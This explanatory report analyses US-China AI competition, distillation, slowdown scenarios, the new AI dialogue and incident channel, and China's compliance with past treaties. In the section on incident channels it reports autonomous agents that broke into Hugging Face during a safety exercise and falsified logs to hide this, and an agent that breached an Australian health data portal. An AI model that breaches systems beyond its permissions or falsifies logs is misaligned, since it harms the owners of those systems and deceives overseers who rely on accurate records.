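Chinese developers have stayed about six months behind American ones with a sixteenth of the compute, partly by learning from them. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* calls this "drafting", as when a cyclist saves energy by riding behind another. Chinese laboratories can adopt methods that American researchers have published and shown to work, without repeating the failed experiments. They can train on the same kinds of data and practice tasks, which are cheaper by then. Some may also benefit from espionage or smuggled chips. ChinaTalk estimates that without this help, China would be 13 to 14 months behind instead of six or seven.

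Distillation is the most disputed form of drafting. A developer may query a stronger model millions of times, partly to capture its reasoning, and then train its own model on the answers. This replaces some of the most expensive work in training, but McGuire stresses that it can't replace all of it, and the rest still takes a lot of compute.

In September 2026 the American security agencies NSA, CISA and FBI published *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies*. They accuse DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI (Zhipu) of extracting billions of tokens (fragments of text) from American models since late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. The agencies say the companies got round bans on users in China by buying premium accounts in bulk and using a grey market of intermediaries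 known as "transfer stations". They also say that Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train its K3 model, and that distillation is the core of these companies' strategy.

The advisory makes a serious accusation, but its dates are inconsistent. It lists the models that DeepSeek allegedly copied between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but the list includes GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out in August and September 2025, long after R1's release in January. DeepSeek could have used them for later versions of V3, but not in the period the agencies give. China's Commerce Ministry rejects such accusations and argues that distillation is common practice. That doesn't fully answer the advisory, because the agencies accept that the technique is legitimate and object to the scale, the targeting of restricted capabilities and the breach of the companies'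 terms.

They advise American companies to share intelligence about suspected campaigns and to alter the answers that suspicious accounts receive. Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026) adds that providers can quietly switch such accounts to weaker models. Tom's Hardware reports that Anthropic strengthened its defences in October and that DeepSeek is now struggling because American developers hide their models' reasoning.

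If the agencies are right that copying is central to China's AI progress, China is less likely to overtake a United States that slowed down, because Chinese companies that depend on American models would have fewer new ones to copy.

### Is China trying to build superintelligence?

If the United States slowed down, China's pace would also depend on its goals and its AI companies' revenue. Chinese businesses, government services and makers of consumer devices now widely use open models built on "good enough" technology, as DW reports, while American companies have spent hundreds of billions of dollars pushing the frontier. AI Plus has the same practical emphasis. According to 80,000 Hours, China's six leading AI companies together earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic do, so they could not pay for an American-sized effort out of their own sales.

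Some Chinese companies do have larger ambitions. Alibaba has a roadmap to superintelligence, and DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, has long described AGI as the company's goal. Moonshot's K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, the adjustable numbers that make up a model, which makes it larger than any recent flagship from DeepSeek or Zhipu. A developer that only wanted a cheap model for offices would hardly need one that large.

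It is hard to tell whether China prefers "good enough" models or lacks the chips for better ones, because a country that wanted superintelligence but couldn't get the hardware would also make the most of cheap models. The weak demand for the H200 is a little more informative. Beijing probably steered companies away from it to protect Chinese chipmakers. That would mean the government was willing to give up some speed now for independence later, which it would be unlikely to do if it expected the race to be over in two years.

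Qian warns Americans not to mistake Chinese ambitions for achievements, and the roadmap and the founder's goal are both ambitions. Current evidence suggests that several companies want to build far more capable AI, while the state mainly wants to use AI and stop depending on American suppliers. But a government content with second place while the lead is out of reach might change its mind if the United States stopped.

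### Slowing down alone, and slowing down together

The table applies the formula to the range of plausible leads. Each result is the number of months until China draws level.

| American lead | US at half speed, China at full speed | US at half speed, China at three quarters | US stopped, China at full speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 8 | 16 | 4 |
| 6 months | 12 | 24 | 6 |
| 9 months | 18 | 36 | 9 |

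If the United States alone stopped all frontier work and China kept its current pace, China would catch up in as many months as it is behind today. A unilateral pause of several years would therefore probably erase the American lead. Amodei makes much the same point in the essay that Qian quotes, where he says that democracies can slow down only by as much as they are ahead.

A shorter or milder slowdown uses up much less of the lead. Six months at half speed uses up three months of it, and the United States could then return to full speed. It would need to know how large its lead was, which is difficult because good estimates range from four months to eight and a Chinese company may have a better model that it hasn't released. A leader that uses AI to speed up its research would also lose more than the amount calculated with the formula, which is based on a constant pace.

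ChinaTalk argues that China would slow down too. In its main scenario, American rules limit U.S. companies' compute or their use of AI to automate research. Each further step in capability takes several times more compute than the last, so a developer that gives up half its chips loses much less than half its progress. Even with half its compute, the American industry would have eight times as much as China's. ChinaTalk expects the United States to lose a good part of its lead in this scenario, but probably not all of it. In another scenario, U.S. companies keep building but hold each new model back for six more months of safety tests. Chinese developers then wait six more months for something to copy, and the true gap stays about the same or grows.

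The argument is strongest for delayed releases and weakest for a complete halt. If American companies stopped training but kept selling their existing models, Chinese developers could copy those models until they had nearly caught up. They would then have to advance using their own research and chips, so a halt would make parity fairly easy and overtaking much harder. Any estimate of how much harder would be a guess, because nobody has seen Chinese developers work without a leader to follow. El Financiero's *La IA china acorta distancias* (2026), a Bloomberg Businessweek article in Spanish, also finds it unclear how a slowdown would change the balance.

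If both countries keep to half speed under a conditional agreement, the American lead stays the same, and the formula gives the damage from cheating. If the lead were six months, a China that secretly returned to full speed would need 12 months to catch up. It would need only six under a mutual halt, so the half-speed agreement gives the United States twice as long to notice a breach. If the United States had secured China's signature by supplying enough chips for a cheating China to run a quarter faster than its present pace, the 12 months would shrink to eight.

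## What have the two governments agreed so far?

American and Chinese officials have held formal talks on AI under two American presidents. By the end of November 2026 they had agreed to set up a regular dialogue and an incident channel. Their leaders had also endorsed human control of AI, though the two governments describe what they endorsed in different words. Neither government has announced a limit on the models its companies may train.

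### Geneva and Lima

In November 2023, at a summit in California, Xi and President Joe Biden agreed that their governments would discuss the risks of advanced AI. Officials met only once before Biden left office, in Geneva on 14 May 2024. The American team came from the National Security Council and the State Department, and Yang Tao of the Foreign Ministry led the Chinese one. The two sides issued no joint statement. The White House said its officials had raised "misuse of AI, including by the PRC" (the People's Republic of China), while China said it had protested against American restrictions on its AI industry.

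The two leaders got further in Lima on 16 November 2024, when, by the White House's account, they affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". The promise required little change, since the United States had made this its own policy in 2022 and neither country has shown any wish to let a computer decide to launch nuclear weapons. A country could also still use AI to search satellite and radar data for signs of an attack, and an officer with ten minutes to decide might simply trust the result.

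Xi accepted this principle while American chip controls were in force, so the controls don't rule out every agreement on AI. This is modest evidence, because a government under pressure can easily sign something that doesn't require it to give anything up.

### From Beijing to New York

Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026. A few days later, Guo Jiakun of China's Foreign Ministry said that the two leaders had held "constructive exchanges" on AI and confirmed that their governments would hold a formal dialogue (South China Morning Post, 2026). DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* collects cautious comments from specialists on technology ties between the two countries, and its introduction refers to the "uncertain promise" of the new channels for consultation.

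The first session came four months later, on 20 September, when Bessent met Vice-Premier He Lifeng in New York shortly before Xi's state visit to Washington. The two teams discussed AI during consultations on trade, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reports Bessent as saying that the United States had proposed that each country notify the other of AI incidents that affect national security. China's Commerce Ministry described the talks as the countries' first dialogue on AI, although they had already held one in Geneva. The ministry probably meant the first under the agreement made in May.

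Security officials and diplomats handled the AI talks in Geneva. By September 2026, the US Treasury and the Chinese vice-premier in charge of trade talks were responsible for them. Officials who also negotiate tariffs can more easily make a deal that includes chips, and Roytburg lists looser chip controls among Xi's main requests for the visit. But trade disputes could now also disrupt the AI talks, and the current trade truce expires in January 2027.

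In public, the leaders sounded further apart than their negotiators. On the morning of 24 September, Trump posted that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China took the same position. He also wrote, "Our guardrail is the DOJ!" (the Department of Justice). A few hours later, Xi stood beside him at the White House and said that the two countries were responsible for keeping AI development "always under human control". *‘Always under human control’* (Stan, 2026) describes China's account of their meeting, in which Xi told Trump that they could continue the dialogue and jointly prevent the misuse of AI.

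### Two texts of one agreement

Each government published its own list of results from the Washington summit. The White House released *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026) late on 25 September, and China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs released *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026) on 26 September. The State Council used the same words on AI as the ministry, according to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). The American wording in the table comes from The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), which quotes the lines on AI, and Tulsa Today's *Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), which reprints most of the White House fact sheet.

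| Subject | White House | Chinese Foreign Ministry |
|---|---|---|
| Status of the dialogue | The two countries "established" it | The two sides "agree on the establishment of" it |
| Name | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Purpose | To exchange views on risks and benefits related to SI | To exchange views on risks and benefits related to AI |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
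| Channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |
| What to call the technology | The leaders agreed to say "super intelligence" rather than "artificial intelligence" | No such item |
| Military crises | No such item in Tulsa Today's reprint | The two militaries will conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible |
| Nuclear arms | Trump advocated three-way arms control talks with Russia and China | No such item |

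The lines on the dialogue and the channel match so closely that officials probably drafted them together. The two governments can also agree on identical phrases when both want to. The White House wrote in *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026), its account of the May summit, that the relationship would rest on "fairness and reciprocity". In September both governments wrote "respect, fairness, and reciprocity". The different names for the technology are therefore probably not an accident of translation.

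Trump wrote after the talks that Xi "seemed to like" the new name. Beijing neither confirmed nor denied this, and its Foreign Ministry said only that China "respects the US side's wording", as Mint's *US-China AI hotline?* reports. The disagreement over the name hardly matters for an incident channel, because the Americans use SI for AI in general and both names cover the same accidents. It would matter a great deal in a limit on training, because a promise not to build "super intelligence" could forbid either systems far beyond human ability or the chatbots people use today. Each government would have an incentive to choose the reading that suited its own companies.

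The dialogue's stated purpose is also narrow. It requires officials to exchange views on risks, but not to reduce them. Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, wanted to keep it that way, writing that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" (quoted in Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*).

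Trump went further on 26 September, telling reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes". According to CBS News, he said the American lead over China was at least a year and perhaps a year and a half, well above the four to eight months that most measurements give. He added that a country in the lead doesn't "open it up" to the other. An incident channel requires both governments to share some information, since a warning about an accident reveals something about the system that caused it.

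### How an incident channel would work

Some people have compared the channel to the "red telephone" of the Cold War (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). Setting up a channel is easier than agreeing on how to use it, and neither government has said which incidents the channel would cover or what each would have to tell the other.

The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 is a useful test case. During a safety exercise, nearly 700 autonomous agents (AI systems that carry out a series of actions on computers without a person directing each one) got into the platform and falsified logs to try to hide what they were doing, according to a Reuters report cited by the American government broadcaster VOA. The agents were built on OpenAI's models. OpenAI's August 2026 report, *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, dates the attack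 to 11–13 July. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, and OpenAI worked out on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible.

Hugging Face is an American company, so this was not an international incident. Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had breached one of its government health data portals, so such accidents can cross borders. If the agents had broken into a Chinese cloud company instead of Hugging Face, the channel would have depended on several arrangements that the two countries have yet to make.

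The US government can't warn Beijing about an incident that OpenAI hasn't reported to it. Paul Triolo of the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge told VOA that both governments would first need to require their major AI companies to report serious incidents. California already requires this, but no federal law does. China's cybersecurity rules require companies to report serious attacks on their own networks, but it is less clear whether the rules cover a laboratory whose model has attacked someone else's network.

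Triolo thinks a likely threshold for disclosure would be an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan, whom VOA also interviewed, expects the two sides to concentrate on incidents that badly hurt people or the economy, such as an AI system accidentally attacking a hospital's computers and forcing it to close. The imagined break-in at the Chinese company would meet Triolo's threshold, but it might well not meet Chan's if nobody had lost money or come to harm. A high threshold would mean fewer awkward disclosures, but it would leave out the incidents from which researchers could learn most about loss of control, such as an agent escaping from a test and doing little damage.

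Technical specialists have to judge within hours whether an intrusion comes from a spy agency, a criminal or a runaway experiment. Triolo suggests that they could work within existing AI safety institutions or new regulators. CAISI is an obvious candidate on the American side, but its nearest Chinese counterpart is a coalition of research bodies with no power over companies. The specialists would also have to check the evidence, since falsified logs could make an early report wrong.

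A useful warning would describe how the AI agents got in, and a hostile recipient could exploit that weakness if not everyone has repaired it yet. The warning would also show the recipient what a rival's unreleased model can do. Triolo thinks the channel's survival would depend on how the two sides protect such information. They could limit the first message to when the attack began, which addresses it came from, how to block it and whether it has stopped, and leave out the model's design.

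Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution distinguishes accidents during AI research from deliberate attacks that use AI. The channel would help most with accidents. Engineers at the Chinese company would see hundreds of coordinated intruders coming from American servers and could easily conclude that the US government had sent the intruders. An early message that a test had gone wrong might prevent retaliation. Sisson says word should reach both leaders quickly if the incident touched nuclear command systems or similarly critical infrastructure.

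The main weakness is that a government that had ordered an attack could falsely call it an accident. Its rival would want technical proof, but that proof is the sensitive information both sides want to protect. Reports could also come too late. OpenAI needed a week after the attack ended to identify its own agents, so a channel limited to confirmed reports would have carried nothing during the most dangerous days. The channel would work better if the victim could also use it to ask whether the other side was responsible for an attack.

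Triolo thinks the channel could remain useful in periods of high tension, but that depends on both governments answering. According to the Pentagon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart in February 2023, after American aircraft shot down a Chinese balloon.

China's agreement to a channel is weak evidence about whether it would accept limits on frontier models, because China gives up almost nothing by joining. The channel's record could be more informative. If Chinese officials reported embarrassing accidents promptly and accurately over several years, Americans would have some evidence about how China behaves when honesty is inconvenient. A lack of reports would be harder to interpret, because China could be hiding accidents or could have had none.

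### What happened in November

On 10 November, Bessent told the National Committee on US-China Relations that the two countries had begun work through the new dialogue. He said it was meant to protect both from the risks of AI and prevent misunderstandings between them, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), a report by the Russian state outlet Sputnik. He expected the two sides to exchange practices for testing models and compare methods of keeping human judgment in command. He also said that they were establishing the incident channel, so it was apparently not yet running seven weeks after the summit.

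Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, three days after the new American chip rule. Xi called on both countries to coordinate against the safety risks of AI and always keep it under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reports that neither side announced a major breakthrough, though China promised more cooperation on AI in its account of the meeting.

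Bessent was more specific the next day, telling the television channel CNBC that the leaders had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes" (Reuters, in The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). He presented the agreement as one of the main achievements of the trip and said that competition over AI would not affect it.

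His phrases set different limits. "Any military decisions" would cover a computer that chooses where to send fuel. He then said that AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions", and later that no major operation "should be launched without a human being involved". Under the last version, a general could launch a swarm of drones and let them pick their own targets. "Involved" is also weaker than the "control" that Biden and Xi endorsed for nuclear weapons, since a person who approves hundreds of machine recommendations an hour is involved in each one without necessarily controlling it.

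Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council supports the principle, but he warns in VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* that unless governments define which decisions belong to people, commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on the machine's recommendations. He adds that China's armed forces want AI to help them decide faster than their enemies. A strict rule would take away some of that speed, which the American armed forces presumably value too.

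VOA reports that no written statement from the meeting includes the military understanding. The line about human control in the Chinese account doesn't mention weapons, and Xi had used almost the same words in Shanghai in July and at the White House in September. Xi may have agreed to something in conversation that his government chose not to publish, or Bessent may have heard Xi's usual formula and given it a military meaning. Bessent was in the room, but he was also promoting the trip's results. It would be unwise to rely on the promise until Beijing repeats it in its own words.

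There is even less evidence for a further agreement on guardrails. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that the leaders agreed to establish "minimum guardrails" for AI safety, and that Trump said they had discussed superintelligence without going into a definition. The article doesn't explain what the guardrails are, and the Chinese account, as Global Times and The Straits Times report it, contains nothing by that name. VOA reports that Trump, in his Shenzhen speech against global regulation, said that AI has "some bad elements" and that "we have to watch it". Those remarks are compatible with an incident channel but don't commit him to anything more.

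It is unclear whether the round of the dialogue promised for November took place. VOA had expected it during or around the Shenzhen summit, but neither its later report nor those in Global Times and The Straits Times mention a separate session. The leaders' own conversation may have counted as that round. In both September texts, the governments promised only an "exchange", and The Korea Times took the American wording to refer to the coming meeting between Trump and Xi. If so, the two governments kept the promise without a meeting between their specialists, who would have to define what counts as an incident.

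Relations in other areas had become more strained by then. China's Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures against the chip rule, and China's suspension of its export bans on several critical minerals was due to expire at the end of November. The two leaders planned to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami.

### What the results amount to

The table places each result on the ladder of agreements, which runs from shared principles at the bottom to verified limits at the top.

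| Result | Step on the ladder | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Geneva talks, May 2024 | Below the first step | Any joint text |
| Lima statement on nuclear weapons, November 2024 | Shared principles, about one use of AI | Any way to check |
| Dialogue, agreed in September 2026 | Below the first step, as a place to talk | Any duty except to meet |
| Incident channel, agreed in September 2026 | Notification of incidents | A definition of an incident and a starting date |
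| Exchange of testing practices, which Bessent expects | Short of common testing standards | An agreed test, or a result that would stop a release |
| Understanding on military AI, November 2026 | Shared principles, about one use of AI | A written text, and confirmation from China |

The two statements on weapons cover particular uses, but neither is a ban of the kind Amodei proposed for biological weapons, because neither creates an obligation that either country could enforce. Nothing in the table limits training or compute, allows inspections of data centres or sets penalties. An American or Chinese company could begin the largest training run in history without breaking any of these promises, and its government would not have to tell the other government.

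China has joined everything in the table that both governments have confirmed, so the broadest version of the claim that it won't join is wrong. This record is little evidence for or against the narrower version, that China won't accept verified limits, because the United States has not publicly offered China such a limit and China has not publicly proposed one.

### Can the relationship bear more?

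Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, who previously worked on the National Security Council, thinks the September results may already be close to the most that the current relationship allows. According to VOA, he reasons that the United States is ahead but China is close enough to believe it can catch up. He still sees some value in the dialogue because it could help both governments understand the risks and build a little confidence.

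Chinese academics were more hopeful in the spring. A commentary from Fudan University (2026) in Shanghai, published ten days after the Beijing summit, described the long-term prospects for cooperation on AI as "promising" and said the meeting had helped bring about a more pragmatic approach to the subject. This conflicts less with McGuire's view than it seems to, because he was talking about the current relationship and the commentary was about the long term. The commentary also came out before the Washington summit, so it can't be read as a response to him.

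Among the Americans VOA interviewed, Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University wanted talks to start with how each country sees the risks and what it can do within its own system to reduce them. Sisson didn't expect a breakthrough in November, but thought even a modest agreement could be a foundation for later cooperation.

Events since September slightly support McGuire's view. If Bessent's account is accurate, the leaders added a principle on military AI within two months, which is more than a strict ceiling would allow. But they wrote nothing down, and the incident channel was still unfinished.

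The original hotline offers some support for Sisson. In June 1963, Washington and Moscow agreed to install it, and less than two months later they signed a treaty banning nuclear tests everywhere except underground. But they had already been negotiating a test ban for almost five years. The United States and China have announced no negotiations on limiting frontier AI that a hotline could help.

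## How have China and the United States treated earlier agreements?

Neither China nor the United States has had to comply with a limit on frontier AI, so the closest evidence of how they would behave is their record on agreements about weapons, hacking, the sea and the atmosphere.

| Agreement | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1968 | Joined in 1992 | Ratified in 1970 |
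| Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, 1972 | Not a party | Left in 2002 |
| Law of the Sea Convention, 1982 | Ratified in 1996; rejected a ruling under it in 2016 | Never joined |
| Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, 1987 | Not a party | Left in 2019 |
| Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer, 1987 | Joined in 1991; illegal production after 2012 | Ratified in 1988 |
| Chemical Weapons Convention, 1993 | Ratified in 1997 | Ratified in 1997; destroyed its stockpile 11 years late |
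| Nuclear test ban, 1996 | Signed, not ratified | Signed, not ratified |
| Understanding on commercial cyber theft, 2015 | Agreed; later thefts, according to US officials | Agreed |
| Iran nuclear deal, 2015 | Stayed in | Left in 2018 |
| Paris climate agreement, 2015 | Joined in 2016 | Joined in 2016, left in 2020, rejoined in 2021, left in 2026 |

### The weapons treaties China joined

The Non-Proliferation Treaty lets countries that exploded a nuclear device before 1967 keep their weapons, while every other member promises not to acquire any. These terms suited China well, because it had tested its first bomb in 1964. It still denounced the treaty for two decades as a superpower monopoly, and joined only in 1992, 24 years after the treaty opened for signature. The central bargain had not changed, but China was trying to end its isolation after the killings around Tiananmen Square. China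 can therefore refuse a treaty for years even when joining seems to be in its interest, and then join for reasons that have little to do with the treaty. An AI agreement would be useless, however, if China took 24 years to join.

A few years later, American intelligence agencies found that a Chinese state company had sold Pakistan about 5,000 ring magnets for machines that enrich uranium. The Chinese government said it had not known of the sale. In May 1996, facing possible American sanctions, it promised not to help nuclear plants that were closed to international inspectors.

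The Chemical Weapons Convention is the best evidence that China can tolerate foreign inspectors. Its members declare factories, including ordinary commercial ones, that make certain chemicals, and open them to inspection. China has one of the world's largest chemical industries, and inspectors have visited its plants for more than 25 years. These inspections go well beyond the visit to abandoned Japanese weapons in Jilin.

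However, China gave up little by joining the Chemical Weapons Convention, because it declared no chemical weapons stockpile. Routine inspections also cover only the sites a country declares. A member can demand a short-notice inspection of an undeclared site, but none did so in the convention's first 25 years. Undeclared data centres would be the main concern in an AI agreement. US law also lets the president refuse an inspection on national security grounds.

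China and the United States both signed the nuclear test ban on 24 September 1996. China had carried out its last announced test two months earlier, so it promised to stop only after finishing its testing programme. The ban can't enter into force until both countries ratify it. In February 2026 an American official accused China of a secret low-yield test in June 2020. China denied it, and the organisation that runs the treaty's monitoring network said its stations had detected nothing consistent with a nuclear test explosion. A small enough explosion can go undetected, so the American accusation and the organisation's statement could both be true.

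### Why China won't accept a number

China has never accepted a numerical limit on its nuclear forces. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute estimated that in January 2025 China had about 600 warheads, compared with about 3,700 in the American military stockpile. When invited to negotiate limits, Beijing has long replied that the countries with the largest arsenals must make deep cuts first. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, expired in February 2026. Trump has since advocated three-way talks with Russia and China, but China's list of results from the September summit does not mention them.

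China's refusal to discuss joining New START is the most worrying precedent for anyone who hopes for verified limits on AI, because China is behind the United States in both nuclear weapons and AI. The refusal also weakens the argument that a shared limit should appeal to the country that is behind. New START allowed the United States and Russia 1,550 deployed warheads each, so China could have accepted the same number and still built many more weapons.

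Part of the explanation applies only to nuclear weapons. A small force deters an attack only if the enemy can't find and destroy all of it, so declaring weapons and allowing inspections is riskier for China than for the United States. A large data centre is hard to hide from satellites anyway, and a country doesn't lose its AI models when a rival learns where the data centre is. But China's demand that the leading country cut first could easily apply to AI too. An agreement that met that demand would let China catch up before its own limit took effect, which Trump would be unlikely to accept.

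### Hacking and the South China Sea

The 2015 cyber understanding shared some difficulties with an AI agreement, because it covered secret work on computers, breaches were hard to attribute, and it had no inspectors. On 25 September 2015 President Barack Obama and Xi agreed that neither government would hack to steal trade secrets for its own companies, or knowingly support such theft. The deal did not cover ordinary espionage. In 2014 the United States had charged five Chinese military officers with hacking to steal trade secrets, and it was preparing sanctions shortly before Xi's visit.

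FireEye, an American security company, reported in 2016 that the Chinese intrusions it could see had fallen from about 60 a month in early 2013 to fewer than ten. But the decline began in 2014, before the deal, and Xi was reorganising the armed forces at the time. Some hackers may also have become better at hiding. In November 2018 a senior official of the US National Security Agency said China had gone well beyond the bounds of the agreement. The following month American prosecutors charged two men with hacking companies on behalf of China's Ministry of State Security. China denied the accusations.

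Most likely, the threat of charges and sanctions reduced the theft for a while, and the promise itself added little. China had less to lose from breaking the promise once relations worsened during the 2018 trade war. The promise was weaker than a verified limit, so its failure is mainly evidence about unverified promises.

China openly rejected a ruling against its claims in the South China Sea. In July 2016, in a case brought by the Philippines, a tribunal under the Law of the Sea Convention found that China had no legal basis for claiming historic rights to resources across most of that sea. China had refused to take part, called the decision null and void, and kept its artificial islands. Large countries do this when a court rules against something they consider vital. The United States rejected a 1986 ruling of the International Court of Justice over its support for rebels in Nicaragua.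 An AI agreement that relied on a tribunal to restrain either country would probably fail in the same way, which is a reason to give the other parties their own means of responding.

### CFC-11

The Montreal Protocol required developing countries to stop producing CFC-11 and similar gases by 2010. CFC-11, once used in refrigeration and to make insulating foam, damages the ozone layer, which protects living things from ultraviolet light. *China's enforcement of international environmental agreements* (Yang, 2024) notes that China had a strong record of complying with the protocol, and received the largest share of the fund through which rich countries pay for developing countries to make this change.

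Governments report their own production under the protocol, and those reports had shown almost no CFC-11 since 2006. Air measurements from remote stations around the world did not match the reports, according to *An unexpected and persistent increase in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11* (Montzka, Dutton and colleagues, 2018). The concentration of the gas fell steadily from 2002 to 2012, then fell about half as fast. By the paper's simplest calculation, emissions rose from about 54,000 tonnes a year to about 67,000. Changes in the circulation of the upper atmosphere could account for at most half of that increase. After 2012, the gas also began to reach an observatory in Hawaii together with other pollutants that come largely from eastern Asia. The most plausible explanation was new, unreported production.

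*Illegal ozone-killer CFCs a major threat requiring swift action*, by the Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group in London, describes undercover evidence that 18 companies in ten Chinese provinces used CFC-11 to make foam. The companies had a motive to use it because China was phasing out the usual substitute, which also harms ozone, and one company told investigators that the substitute cost about $150 a tonne more. Another said that contacts in the local environment office warned it before inspections, according to Cooling Post, a trade publication.

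Chinese delegates at first rejected the group's findings. At a July 2018 meeting of the protocol's members, they complained of "baseless accusations" and asked other countries to condemn the report, though they praised the scientists' paper. Reuters (2018) reported that the environment ministry announced national inspections of the foam industry on 3 August. Yang writes that by October inspectors had checked 1,172 companies, found CFC-11 in the products of ten, and discovered two illegal production sites with a total of 29.9 tonnes of the chemical. In November China told the other members that its monitoring was "extremely weak".

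Scientists had meanwhile traced the gas more precisely. *Increase in CFC-11 emissions from eastern China based on atmospheric observations* (Rigby, Park and colleagues, 2019) used measurements from stations at Gosan in South Korea and Hateruma in Japan, which often receive air from eastern China. The researchers ran weather models to work out where each plume of polluted air had come from, according to Dialogue Earth's *How we traced mystery emissions of CFCs back to eastern China*. The increase in emissions came mainly from in and around Shandong and Hebei provinces.

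The protocol's scientific panel put the measurements together in 2021. These are the changes in emissions, in tonnes a year, from Chipperfield, Hegglin and colleagues (2021), in *Report on the Unexpected Emissions of CFC-11*:

| | Rise after 2012 | Fall by 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| World | 13,000 ± 5,000 | 18,000 ± 6,000 |
| Eastern China | 7,000 ± 4,000 | 10,000 ± 3,000 |

Eastern China accounted for about 60% (±40 percentage points) of the global rise. Nobody has identified the source of the rest, partly because few other regions have suitable monitoring stations. Because the emissions lasted only a few years, Chipperfield and colleagues expect them to delay the ozone layer's recovery worldwide by only 0.4 to 1.3 years.

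Chinese regulators would probably have kept missing the problem without outsiders. China Daily reports that they found 14 cases involving CFC-11 and seized 84 tonnes between 2010 and mid-2018, while eastern China was emitting thousands of extra tonnes every year. Even the 2018 campaign missed a good deal. Cooling Post reports that an unannounced inspection in 2019 found that one company had illegally bought and used 849.5 tonnes, and that the case led to China's first prison sentence over the gas.

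Exposure may not have caused the whole decline. Making CFC-11 can also release two related chemicals, and Chipperfield and colleagues found that emissions of these from eastern China fell in about 2016 and 2017. Illegal production may have started to shrink, then, before anyone reported it publicly. Exposure did lead to reforms that Yang describes, including portable detectors for inspectors, rewards for whistleblowers and, in 2024, much higher penalties. The risk of losing funding may also have helped. In July 2018, Japan warned that it might be difficult to keep supporting the fund at the same level if developing countries were still producing the gas.

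China corrected the breach, which is encouraging, but five years passed between the first new emissions and the first public report. The ozone layer could tolerate that delay, but in AI it would be long enough to erase an American lead of four to eight months. A breach of an AI agreement would also be harder to detect, because a training run doesn't release a distinctive gas that can be measured from another country, as these emissions were in South Korea.

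Yang says that the illegal factories inspectors found were small and underground, and there is no evidence that leaders in Beijing wanted them. The CFC-11 case is therefore better evidence of whether the Chinese government can police its industry than of whether the government itself would cheat. A handful of frontier AI developers should be easier to police than thousands of foam makers, but a secret project with the state's help would be much harder for foreigners to uncover than a factory that sold its product online.

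Factories create HFC-23, a powerful greenhouse gas, as a by-product of making a refrigerant. Measured emissions are far higher than governments report, and scientists can't fully trace the excess. According to Inside Climate News' *A Restricted Climate Super Pollutant Is Pumped Out at Far Higher Levels*, the protocol's executive secretary said the amounts countries claim to destroy are "taken at the face value". The monitoring network can't measure emissions from India, Russia or parts of China outside the east.

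The CFC-11 case led the protocol's members to decide to extend that network, according to one of its scientists in an account from the University of Bristol, but progress has been slow. In 2024 the members approved $400,000 to assess possible sites, and two years later, at a meeting in Bangkok, they were still discussing regional monitoring, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 13–17 July 2026* (2026). Members can also suspend a country's trading rights under the protocol, but they first did so in November 2025, to North Korea. China received no formal penalty over CFC-11, and its trade would be far harder to cut off than North Korea's.

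### How the United States joins and leaves

Under the American constitution, a president can ratify a treaty only if two thirds of the senators present approve. If all 100 vote, 34 can block it. No party has held two thirds of the seats since 1967, so a treaty needs support from both parties. In 1999, the Senate rejected the nuclear test ban treaty, which got 48 votes. Treaties can still pass, especially when industry wants them. In 2022, the Senate approved an amendment to the Montreal Protocol, which American manufacturers backed, by 69 votes to 27.

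Presidents often avoid a Senate vote by making an executive agreement, which rests on their own powers or on laws that Congress has already passed. Obama joined the Paris agreement this way. The Iran deal was weaker, a set of political commitments that nobody signed. Iran limited its nuclear programme in return for relief from sanctions. A later president can undo such arrangements without asking Congress. Trump left the Iran deal in May 2018, while international inspectors were reporting that Iran was keeping its main nuclear commitments. So an agreement can collapse because a new president dislikes it, even if inspections work and the other side complies.

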